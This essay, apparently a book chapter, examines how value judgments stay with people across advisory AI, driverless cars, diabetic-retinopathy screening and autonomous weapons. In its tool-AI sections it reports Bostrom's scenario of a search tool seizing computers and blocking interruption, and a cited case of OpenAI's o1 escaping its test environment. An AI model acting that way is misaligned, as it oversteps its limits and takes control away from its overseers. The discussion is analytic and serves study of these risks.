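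### How far people follow advice

Leaving the decision to a person achieves little if the person accepts whatever the system recommends. Psychologists call this excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when other instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. On the monitoring task, they did worse than volunteers without it.

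Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, reviewed research on this tendency, much of it on computer aids for clinicians. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. That increase is substantial, but it also implies that many users rejected bad advice or would have made the same mistake without it.

People can also rely on machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. So people who review advice don't simply approve it, but they don't check it reliably either. How readily they accept it probably depends on how often they have seen it fail. This is a problem for tool AI, because users of a system that seldom errs get little practice at catching its errors.

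Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes this process in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also reports that people paid to rate language models' output are easily fooled by fluent but wrong text.

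Deferring to a chess program makes sense because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the program is better at it. The cancer patient may be wise to trust the program's figure of 60% if its past estimates have been accurate, but a patient who simply takes the plan at the top of the list also accepts somebody else's criterion for ranking the plans. The experiments on automation bias use tasks with a correct answer, so they don't measure how often people let a system choose the criterion for them. A clinic could make this less likely by asking patients what matters most to them before showing any ranking.

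### Dangers in the search itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful enough tool could be dangerous even before it gives anyone a report to act on. In passages that Gwern quotes, a programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to find one. To search a huge space efficiently, the software may first plan the search, including where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computers. If the software is capable enough, the plan most likely to succeed might begin with acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting. Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build an agent on purpose, because its programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine what it does.

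Karnofsky's two steps don't rule this out, because they separate finding a plan from carrying it out, and Bostrom is concerned with what the software does while it is still finding one. The danger arises only if the software can affect the world during its search. A route planner that can only read a stored map can't do this, however clever its search is. But a system that can run programs and reach the internet while it searches has many ways to affect the world, even if its only official output is a paragraph of advice.

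There is some evidence that current systems pursue goals by means their designers didn't expect. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The episode shows that a designer who wants a tool has to restrict what the system can do while it is working out an answer, as well as afterward. It doesn't show that a system unable to issue commands to a computer would become an agent, because o1 already had that ability.

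*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes a subtler way for a tool to become an agent. A tool asked for the best plan within its owner's means will consider everything the owner has, including the tool itself. The best plan may well be to let the tool run things, and the owner may well agree. In that case the owner removes the tool's limit after the tool has done nothing but give advice.

### Scientist AI

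Karnofsky's tool still searches for the action that best serves a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, an adviser that has no goal and only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true given X. To do so it averages over the theories:

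**P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)**, summed over the theories T, where D is the data.

Suppose a patient has a fever, and the data make an infection 70% likely and a reaction to a drug 30% likely. If antibiotics would bring the fever down within three days in 80% of infections and 20% of drug reactions, the chance that they will do so for this patient is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The machine would print only that figure, and the doctor would have to decide whether to give the antibiotics.

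Bengio and colleagues describe agency as combining intelligence, the ability to affect the world (affordances) and the pursuit of goals. They want their proposed system, Scientist AI, to keep the intelligence but have far fewer affordances and no goals. Much of their argument depends on each question having only one correct probability, given the world model. An adviser with many acceptable answers could pick the one that most influences its reader, but a perfectly trained Scientist AI would have no such choice. Real training only approximates that ideal, and they treat the resulting errors as central to the remaining research. Their strict guarantees hold only in the limit, as computing power grows.

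Two other features of Scientist AI address problems raised in the debate over tool AI. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and people lie, make mistakes and pursue goals of their own. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as an observation and "the drug is safe" as a separate, hidden fact that might explain it. It could also make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it could gain nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast like the one that killed the patient with the disease. But those predictions can be wrong when people act on them. For example, a forecast of flood deaths that ignores the effect of a warning will be too high if the warning leads people to leave town.

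Bengio and colleagues expect the system to help scientists, to help researchers build safer AI, and to act as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. Suppose an office sets the limit at 1%. If an agent proposes to delete some old files and the guardrail estimates a 2% chance that someone still needs one of them, it blocks the deletion.

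People at the office made two value judgments here when they decided that losing a needed file counts as harm and that 1% was the highest risk they would accept. Bengio and colleagues leave these risk tolerances to people. It also seems impossible to them to write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every possible case, so "harm" in the guardrail's question will have to rely on an imperfect definition. Using the system as a guardrail also goes beyond pure advice, because nobody reviews each decision. People make the judgment in advance, as they do when they set a classifier's threshold.

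The design also doesn't stop anyone from turning the predictor into an agent. A user could ask which action would best achieve some goal, carry it out, enter what happened and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps without the user. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent it.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, and it had about 30 employees in 2026. Its 2026 hiring page lists scientific discovery and overseeing agents as intended uses. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case, the paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper gives a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. This theoretical progress addresses the fear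 that a system trained to imitate people will acquire hidden aims.

LawZero's list of papers also includes a non-technical overview, which bases the design on the principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world should go. That is plausible for a question such as "Will the fever fall within three days?" but less so for "Will this post cause harm?" or "Is this growth a tumor?", because someone has to decide what "harm" and "tumor" cover before either question has a probability. Douglas's pathologists had no known stake in how the world should go, but they still had to decide how to classify the borderline growths.

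### Whether agents will displace tools

An AI that only gives advice protects nobody if people prefer to buy AI that acts. Gwern gives two reasons to expect that they will, the first of which is economic. People want a result, such as arriving at their destination, and advice, such as directions, is only a substitute. A human step also limits how fast the whole process can run. If a person's review takes up half the time between a price change and a trade, making every other step instantaneous would only double the speed. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the person.

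Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine and which experiments to try learns faster than one that has to take whatever it is given. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and rose above human level only after playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that acting is one of the main ways both machines and animals learn. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as any tool.

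This second argument is weaker than it looks as a case against advice-only products. Most of Gwern's examples concern choices made during training or inside a calculation, such as which images to learn from or which part of a picture to examine closely. A company can train a system that way and still sell a version that only makes recommendations, just as a chess program that learned by playing itself can suggest moves to a human player. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, but this ability doesn't ensure that it will refrain from acting when it should.

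Drexler expects less pressure toward agents than Gwern does. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the fact that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. The result would be a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job, including some that develop new services. One might propose designs for a bridge, another might look for flaws in them, and a third might predict which features the public would object to. People would choose the goals. Drexler said at the EA Global (2018) conference that agents would exist in this world, but as products among others rather than as its central feature.

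Bostrom argued that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, since the tasks are too varied and keep changing. Drexler answers that the development of new services can itself be automated, which has become more plausible now that AI writes so much software. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines, and that human oversight often adds value rather than delay. But dividing the work among services also spreads the value judgments among them. Whoever trains a service to predict public objections decides whose objections count, and an engineer who sees only its output may not realize that anyone made that choice.

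Developers have mostly moved toward building agents, as Gwern predicted. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult, in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies are trying to make their systems act more like agents because users want that.

However, developers who are exploring agents may not have handed them any important decisions. Drexler's claim was about strategic decisions, and a company that lets an agent order printer paper may still want its directors to decide whether to close a factory. So the commercial interest in agents supports Gwern's economic argument, at least for everyday tasks, but doesn't settle the dispute about strategic decisions.

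The move to agents counts against part of Karnofsky's case. He answered the objection that people would race to build agents by saying that anyone who released a powerful agent before being sure of it would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed, and that the remedy was security against such people. But ordinary companies now sell agents openly to customers who want them. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2012 that most software already acts without asking. A car's stability control, for example, makes corrections without waiting for the driver's approval.

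Even small everyday tasks can involve several value judgments. If a tool only drafts a reply to a grieving colleague, the user can notice that it is too brisk before sending it, but an agent that sends the reply itself decides how warm it should be. A company could require the user's approval for certain actions, such as every message to a person and every purchase above $50, but it would have to choose those categories in advance, and users who found the requests tiresome could turn them off.

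Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. A hospital, for instance, can require a doctor to sign every treatment plan, even if the software could act alone. But the hospital has to pay for the doctor's time, and if it allows one minute per plan, the doctor will sign without time to ask which options the program left out.

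## Limiting where and when a system works: driving and medical diagnosis

A driverless car must sometimes make a split-second decision with no time to consult anyone, as Chai and Railton point out. Its makers therefore limit where and when it may drive itself, by choosing the roads, weather and hours. Makers of medical software can similarly specify which patients, disease and camera it may be used with. Such limits avoid hard value judgments only if the chosen setting contains no situations that call for them.

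### The operational design domain

Engineers call the chosen setting the operational design domain, usually defined as the operating conditions for which a given driving system is specifically designed. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. A domain can specify places, times of day, weather and the presence or absence of certain traffic. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the examples of a slow shuttle that might keep to fixed routes through a town, among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system that might work only on four-lane divided roads in dry conditions.

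A domain is specific to one vehicle system. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), it changes whenever engineers alter the sensors or the design, so the same foggy road could be inside one car's domain and outside another's. University of York's *Defining the operating environment* explains that the car must drive safely within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping. If engineers cannot show that the car does all of this, they may have to narrow the domain further.

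A car can easily detect some boundaries, such as the edge of its approved area, by comparing its position with a map. But a road that was clear when a trip began may be icy ten minutes later, so the car also needs what EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* describes as live evidence that it is still inside its limits.

The robotaxi company Waymo has a very wide operating domain. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all types of road, all speed limits and all hours of the day in the approved parts of California. It includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the current area in November 2025. CBS News reported that it takes in the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Until then, Waymo's northern area covered only the San Francisco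 Peninsula and San Jose. The state's utilities commission separately reviews the passenger service, and its letter (CPUC, 2026) deals with Waymo's passenger safety plan for the larger area.

Waymo has also started to operate in colder cities. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, the company's coldest city until then. Waymo hopes to open in Munich by late 2027. Under European Union rules, regulators approve a system's weather limits as part of its domain, and the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" when it reaches the domain's boundary.

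To prepare for snow, Waymo sorted winter roads into types, including icy streets, slushy streets, well-plowed roads and roads with a light dusting (*Creating an All-Weather Driver*, 2025). Cameras and other sensors can detect which type a road is. But someone has to decide before the first storm how much snow counts as "widespread", and that decision is partly a value judgment, because a stricter cutoff prevents some crashes and leaves more people without a ride home in bad weather.

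Most of these limits concern what a car can see and how well its tires grip the road, and they do little to keep it away from morally difficult situations. An empty, snowbound country lane is outside Waymo's California domain, but the street outside a school at closing time is inside it. According to Waymo's statement, a trained driver in the car may take over to support safety, compliance with traffic law or "community values", but a driverless car has nobody in the seat to do this.

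### Adding moral limits to the domain

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose extending the engineers' idea to a "moral operational design domain", to keep people in control of AI systems and morally responsible for what the systems do. An ordinary domain describes where a system *can* work, and a moral domain adds where it *ought* to. Somebody can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but ought to use it only on nails.

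The same distinction applies to one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' main examples, software that scores job applicants from video interviews. It analyzes each applicant's facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to estimate traits such as creativity. The software can score anybody with a webcam, but that doesn't settle whether it should score someone whose face is partly paralyzed after a stroke. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues allow that people may conclude that a system is completely unacceptable in some contexts.

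They require designers to define the moral domain explicitly and to build in concrete means of keeping the system inside it. Designers would write the definition by listing the features of the setting and then finding out which moral reasons matter there, through case reviews, interviews and workshops. For a car, the reasons might include avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence. Designers could enforce the limits by borrowing from aviation, where "envelope protection" blocks pilot commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe operating range. They could also use geofencing, which confines a vehicle to an area on a map.

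Writing the definition serves the same purpose as an audit, but enforcing it is much harder. Suppose a company wants its cars to avoid streets where children are likely to run into the road. It can put a geofence around a school from three to four o'clock on weekdays. Like the list of slurs used to identify hate speech, this rule is easy to apply exactly but sometimes wrong. It will keep cars away even on school holidays, and let them drive past a children's birthday party two streets away.

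Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognize this problem. They expect the boundaries of a moral domain to remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and many relevant features have no natural measure. They propose that people, rather than the AI, should decide if and when a system may depart from its limits. This works for the car in their example because its driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In an empty robotaxi, the car's programmers have to make that decision without seeing the street in question.

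### Crash dilemmas

The best-known moral worry about driverless cars is that one will have to choose whom to hit. Many engineers think this worry is unimportant if the cars drive well in a carefully chosen setting. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's project, said its cars had never had to choose between hitting a baby stroller and a grandmother. He thought a car facing such a choice would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. Even then, he thought, it should almost always brake hard, because it detects what is directly ahead most reliably and has the most precise control when braking.

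In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) defends a stronger version of this view. Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tires behave and how little the car can know in such a moment. The physics gives this some support, because a tire has limited grip and turning uses grip that the car needs for braking. On a simple model, a car that uses 60% of its grip to turn has 80% left for braking. It will therefore hit whatever is in its new path at a higher speed, and it may know less about what is there.

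If Davnall is right, the rule "brake and stay straight" comes close to passing the test for a scope limit, because the car only needs to detect that a collision is likely. The rule still assumes that the right action is the one with the lowest total risk, whoever bears it. Most people would probably accept that assumption when nobody has time to find out more.

Traffic law may settle other cases. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on the problem with Ford, considers a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane, so that the car must hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes looks for the answer in the duties drivers owe one another under traffic laws and court decisions. Where those duties are clear, legislators and judges have already made the hard judgment, and they have more authority to make it than a car company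 does.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, replies that an event that is rare for one driver is not rare for a fleet. Suppose a real dilemma comes up once in 100 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would face one about every 7,700 years. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles without a driver by October 2025, so at that rate the company should have expected about one dilemma by then. Kirchmair adds that a human driver in an emergency reacts in a fraction of a second, while a company has time to decide in advance what its cars will do. People may therefore judge the company more harshly for the same choice.

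### Everyday risk

A more serious objection to the engineers' view is that even ordinary driving raises difficult ethical questions. Kirchmair argues that one such question is how likely a collision must be before a car should refuse to begin a maneuver. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* likewise describes driving as a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and a single dramatic choice as a poor model of its ethical problems.

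Speed is a simple example. A car traveling at speed v that brakes with a steady deceleration a needs a distance of

**d = v² / 2a**

to stop. With good brakes on a dry road, a is about 23 feet per second squared. A car that brakes instantly from 30 miles per hour then needs about 42 feet, and from 20 miles per hour about 19 feet. If a child steps out 30 feet ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 16 miles per hour. Both cars did the right thing once they saw the child. The difference lies in the speed their engineers had chosen for that street, where driving at 20 instead of 30 costs the passengers an extra minute per mile.

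A car's lane position and the gap it leaves can move risk from one person to another. When a car passes between a cyclist on its right and oncoming trucks on its left, moving a foot to the left makes the cyclist safer but puts the passengers in more danger. If the car waits behind the cyclist until the trucks have gone, everybody in front is safer, but the drivers behind lose time and one of them may try a reckless overtake. Better sensors would not show how to weigh the cyclist's safety against the passengers'.

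bidt's *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles* points out that human drivers make these decisions about speed and distance individually, within the rules of the road. When a company programs a fleet, it makes them for thousands of cars at once. This has an advantage, because a company can study the results and regulators can ask to see the policy. It also means that a small preference for passengers over cyclists would be repeated on every street in the domain.

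Restricting where a driving system operates can remove some choices about how to distribute risk among road users. A system that works only on motorways without pedestrians or cyclists never has to decide how closely to pass a bicycle, though it still has to choose its speed and its distance from other vehicles. A robotaxi that serves a whole city faces nearly all of these choices. A well-chosen domain can make crash dilemmas rare, but for a useful taxi, engineers still have to decide how to distribute everyday risk within any legal limits.

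### The German rules

Germany tried to settle some of these judgments publicly. The federal transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, led by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, that included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 5 directly adopts the strategy of narrowing. It calls for technology that prevents dilemmas from arising, by means that include limiting cars to "controllable traffic environments".

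The commission did not expect this to succeed every time. Where harm is unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must be programmed to accept damage to property or injury to animals if this prevents injury to people. In rule 8, the commission concluded that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable choice between one human life and another, because too much depends on the actual situation and how the people in it behave. It recommended that an independent public agency study such accidents and collect the lessons.

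Rule 9 forbids any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". These two statements are consistent if the permission covers policies that lower everyone's risk in advance, such as choosing braking software that injures ten people a year over software that injures fifteen, and the ban covers steering a car into one person to spare two. The rule also forbids people who take part in creating the risk from sacrificing people who do not, which seems to count against protecting passengers at the expense of a bystander.

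The ban on personal features is clearer than most rules in this area, and an engineer can apply it by keeping age and gender out of the part of the program that handles unavoidable crashes. But a careful driver slows down more for a small child near the curb than for an adult, and rule 5 calls for driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The car may therefore need to recognize a child in ordinary traffic and then ignore the child's age once a crash is unavoidable. Since the chance of a crash rises gradually, engineers have to decide when the car should make that switch.

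The commission's report became the basis of Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which requires every self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. Kirchmair criticizes the act for not regulating dilemmas more fully. He argues that the law should decide them because otherwise companies will, and a Mercedes representative had already said that its cars would put their occupants first. Kirchmair also thinks the state's duty to protect life gives it a strong reason to minimize harm, perhaps even by offsetting lives against one another, which the commission had ruled out.

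### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Medical screening is a much more favorable case. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and more than 24,000 Americans lose some of their vision to it each year. Doctors can treat it best when they find it early, but fewer than half of patients follow the recommended schedule of eye exams. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* gives its current name as LumineticsCore.

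American regulators limit a medical device through its "indications for use", which state its purpose and the patients it may be used on. The FDA's decision summary, available as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to detecting diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics may use it only with images from the Topcon NW400 camera. The FDA also requires warnings against using the system to screen for anything else, a training program for operators, and a protocol for judging when a change to the software could affect safety. The system can give a doctor only two medical results, which Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes as instructions to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. It gives neither result if the images are too poor.

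The software enforces only part of this limit. It can reject a blurred photograph, but the clinic has to screen out patients the system isn't meant for. For example, a nurse has to ask whether a patient is pregnant. The FDA's announcement, as printed by Drug Discovery and Development, excludes pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the authorization. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the AI's results.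 IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it.

For the 819 people with both a usable AI result and an expert grade, the results were as follows.

| | Experts found referable disease | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| AI did not refer the patient | 25 | 556 |

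The system caught 87.2% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 90.7% of healthy ones (its specificity). These figures differ slightly from the raw counts because of statistical adjustments, including one for the researchers' deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients. Both beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The system produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the experts could grade, and it caught every case of the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

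Later evidence is mostly encouraging, though ordinary clinics may get fewer usable images. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers 1,350 patients screened in routine use from 2021 to 2023. The system could not read the images of 209 of them, about 15%. It classified 795 patients as free of retinopathy, and two retinal specialists agreed in every case. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer was reporting use in over 1,000 clinics by 2026 and was accepting liability for the results by contract.

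### The judgments behind a referral

People made several value judgments before the system was used on patients. The most important was how much disease justifies a referral. The cutoff is level 35 on a standard severity scale, or any swelling of the central retina. It follows the American Academy of Ophthalmology's guidance that patients with mild disease need only a yearly check, while those with more severe disease need closer attention. People also chose the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and the 12-month interval.

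These judgments were fairly easy to make in advance because neither kind of error is usually disastrous. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a case the system misses. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that doctors recommend every year anyway, and a specialist checks the eye before anyone treats it. Both errors also mainly affect the same patient, whereas a car's choice between a cyclist and its passengers affects different people.

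A diagnostic system's false alarms can still harm other patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with human graders on 758 patients. The system caught 141 of the 142 who needed a referral, but also flagged 191 who did not. In a region with few eye specialists, those 191 appointments could delay treatment for other patients, and a health service would have to decide whether the extra caution was worth the delays.

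The measured accuracy also depends on how experts define referable disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded the same patients by two standards. The system's sensitivity was 91% by a European standard and 68% by an international one. A clinic that relies on the 91% figure is also accepting the European standard's definition of referable disease.

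The system does not look for other eye diseases. Abràmoff and colleagues give a good reason: early detection has proven benefits for retinopathy but not yet for glaucoma or macular degeneration. In their trial, the system passed 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. They estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma, but caution that the trial was not designed to measure this.

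The FDA relied on patients continuing to see an eye specialist as usual, both to find other diseases and to catch some of the retinopathy that the system misses. But the case for the system began with the fact that fewer than half of patients get their eye examinations on schedule. A narrow test clearly helps someone who would otherwise have had no examination. But a patient who is told "screen again in 12 months" may assume that both eyes are healthy and skip the appointment at which a specialist would have found glaucoma. A clinic could reduce that risk by booking the full examination before the patient leaves.

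## Limiting a weapon to certain classes of target

Armed forces can limit what a weapon attacks as well as where it works. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Deciding whom to kill in a war is among the hardest value judgments, and few people would trust a machine with it. Some engineers and lawyers have therefore proposed that these weapons fire only at certain kinds of object, such as missiles or tanks.

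### Canning's proposal

John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006) that an armed robot should act by itself only to find and destroy the enemy's weapons. If commanders needed to attack a person, perhaps to disable the enemy's command structure, a human operator would take control of the robot remotely.

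The military kept a human operator in charge of every armed unmanned system to avoid killing someone by accident. Canning thought this would make large numbers of the systems too expensive and too slow, which was the main reason for limiting their targets. Canning also believed that needless destruction makes a lasting peace harder to secure. A robot that attacked only weapons could first warn enemy soldiers, who could then drop their weapons and live.

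The law of war allows attacks on both people and things if they are valid military objectives. Canning started from this rule and excluded people as targets.

| Valid military objectives | What the law allows forces to attack | What an autonomous weapon would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both the person and the thing | Both | The thing only |
| The thing only | The thing | The thing |
| The person only | The person | Nothing |
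| Neither | Nothing | Nothing |

The law did not require this restriction. Canning quotes an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who says forces could often target either the gun or the individual holding it, and "legally there's no difference". Canning's table accordingly marks the last row "can't target" and the row above it "won't target". Canning hoped giving up some lawful targets would overcome political and legal objections to autonomous weapons.

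Canning lists five American systems as precedents. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile flew a winding search pattern and used radar to find its target. The CAPTOR mine ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it heard a submarine. Aegis warships have a mode that handles an air attack from detection to firing without human action. The Phalanx gun shoots at missiles and aircraft that have come close to a ship, and Patriot batteries intercept missiles from the ground. A Patriot crew that detects a missile 50 miles away, traveling at five times the speed of sound, has less than a minute to respond. Canning writes that each system targets "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", although people may still die as a result.

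These precedents are narrower than Canning's proposal. They show that a navy was willing to automate attacks on ships, submarines, aircraft and missiles, mostly at sea or in the air, where fewer civilian objects resemble the target than on land. A rifle in a village is a much harder case because a shepherd may carry the same rifle as an enemy fighter, and a robot that destroys a rifle in someone's hands will probably injure or kill that person. Programming the robot to target rifles rather than people would therefore do little to protect people.

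### How a target profile triggers a strike

A weapon cannot directly detect that something is an enemy or a military objective. Its sensors collect data, which the system compares with a target profile, a pattern such as a shape or a heat or radar signature. If the data fit the profile, the system applies force. Richard Moyes describes this process in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organization that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons.

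A gunner who fires a shell chooses a place and time because they believe the target is there, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target. The weapon then attacks wherever and whenever its sensors find a match within the area and period of its operation.

Landmines are the simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when a weight of more than about 10 kilograms presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150. Article 36 distinguishes these weight profiles from the targets the designers had in mind. A small child is heavy enough to set off a mine meant for soldiers, and a school bus can set off one meant for military vehicles. The designer has substituted something a machine can measure for what people care about, as when arrests are used to stand in for crimes.

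A designer can narrow a profile by requiring several signs at once, such as a tank's shape together with the heat of its engine. Article 36 notes that a very narrow profile misses real targets, for instance when mud or camouflage changes their appearance, while a crude one matches many other things. A crude profile therefore needs stricter limits on where people use the weapon. If a weapon attacks anything with a hot vehicle engine, a commander who releases it over a road that civilians also use has to know that their cars fit the profile.

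### Why a target's legal status must stay stable

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, has developed the most detailed legal argument for limiting targets. It sets out the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and later reissued with a summary.

1. The law of war requires people, rather than machines, to judge whether an attack is lawful.
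2. Nobody intervenes between the activation of an autonomous weapon and its strikes, so people must make that judgment when they activate it.
3. At that moment, the user doesn't know what will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when.
4. The user must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active.
5. This is possible only if the legal status of the weapon's targets is likely to stay the same until the strike.

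Step 2 depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC holds that each attack begins at activation, partly because that is the last point at which a person is certain to be involved. It also cites a 1996 treaty on mines that applies several rules about attacks from the moment somebody lays a mine. The ICRC's view is weaker for a slow weapon with a good video link, because a human supervisor can judge some strikes later and cancel them. But the supervisor of a gun that has seconds to stop a missile can judge very little.

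The ICRC limits the classes of target because of the fifth step. In law, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Its contribution can come from its nature, use, purpose or location.

| Source of the military contribution | Example | How long the object's status is likely to last |
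|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, warship or military radar | Usually as long as the object is in service |
| Use | A hotel that houses troops | While the troops are there |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | While they intend to cross it |
| Location | A hill | While its position matters to the fighting |

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon at noon can expect an enemy warship to still be a warship at six o'clock, but troops using a hotel may have left by then, and a family may have moved in. It is even harder to judge whether an object is a target because of its purpose, since that depends on how the enemy intends to use it. The ICRC doubts that anyone could write a target profile that captures the many small signs of such an intention. It therefore wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships.

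The ICRC contrasts a weapon that attacks a type of enemy submarine with one that attacks utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. The first recognizes its target by features such as sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, and a merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. The second could easily strike similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

The submarine is a better target because its status is stable and because it is easy to distinguish from civilian objects. Some objects have only one of these advantages. A large hotel is easy to recognize, but it may be a barracks one week and a hospital the next. An ordinary van that an army has bought and will keep for years has a fairly stable status, but it looks like every other van of that model. A better sensor might distinguish the army's van from the others, perhaps by reading its number plate. The hotel's use could still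 change, however, and the weapon would have to detect that change before it fired.

Even a weapon that could detect how people were using an object would sometimes have to make a value judgment. Suppose a truck carries flour both to a garrison and to the village beside it. Two careful lawyers could agree on the number of sacks and still disagree about whether the truck contributes effectively enough to military action to count as a military objective. The ICRC says such definitions require "values-based assessments" that nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. Like "hate speech", the term "military objective" can contain a value judgment that a designer has to find. A list of tanks, warships and missiles replaces the term with descriptions, and the people who write the list make most of the judgment in advance.

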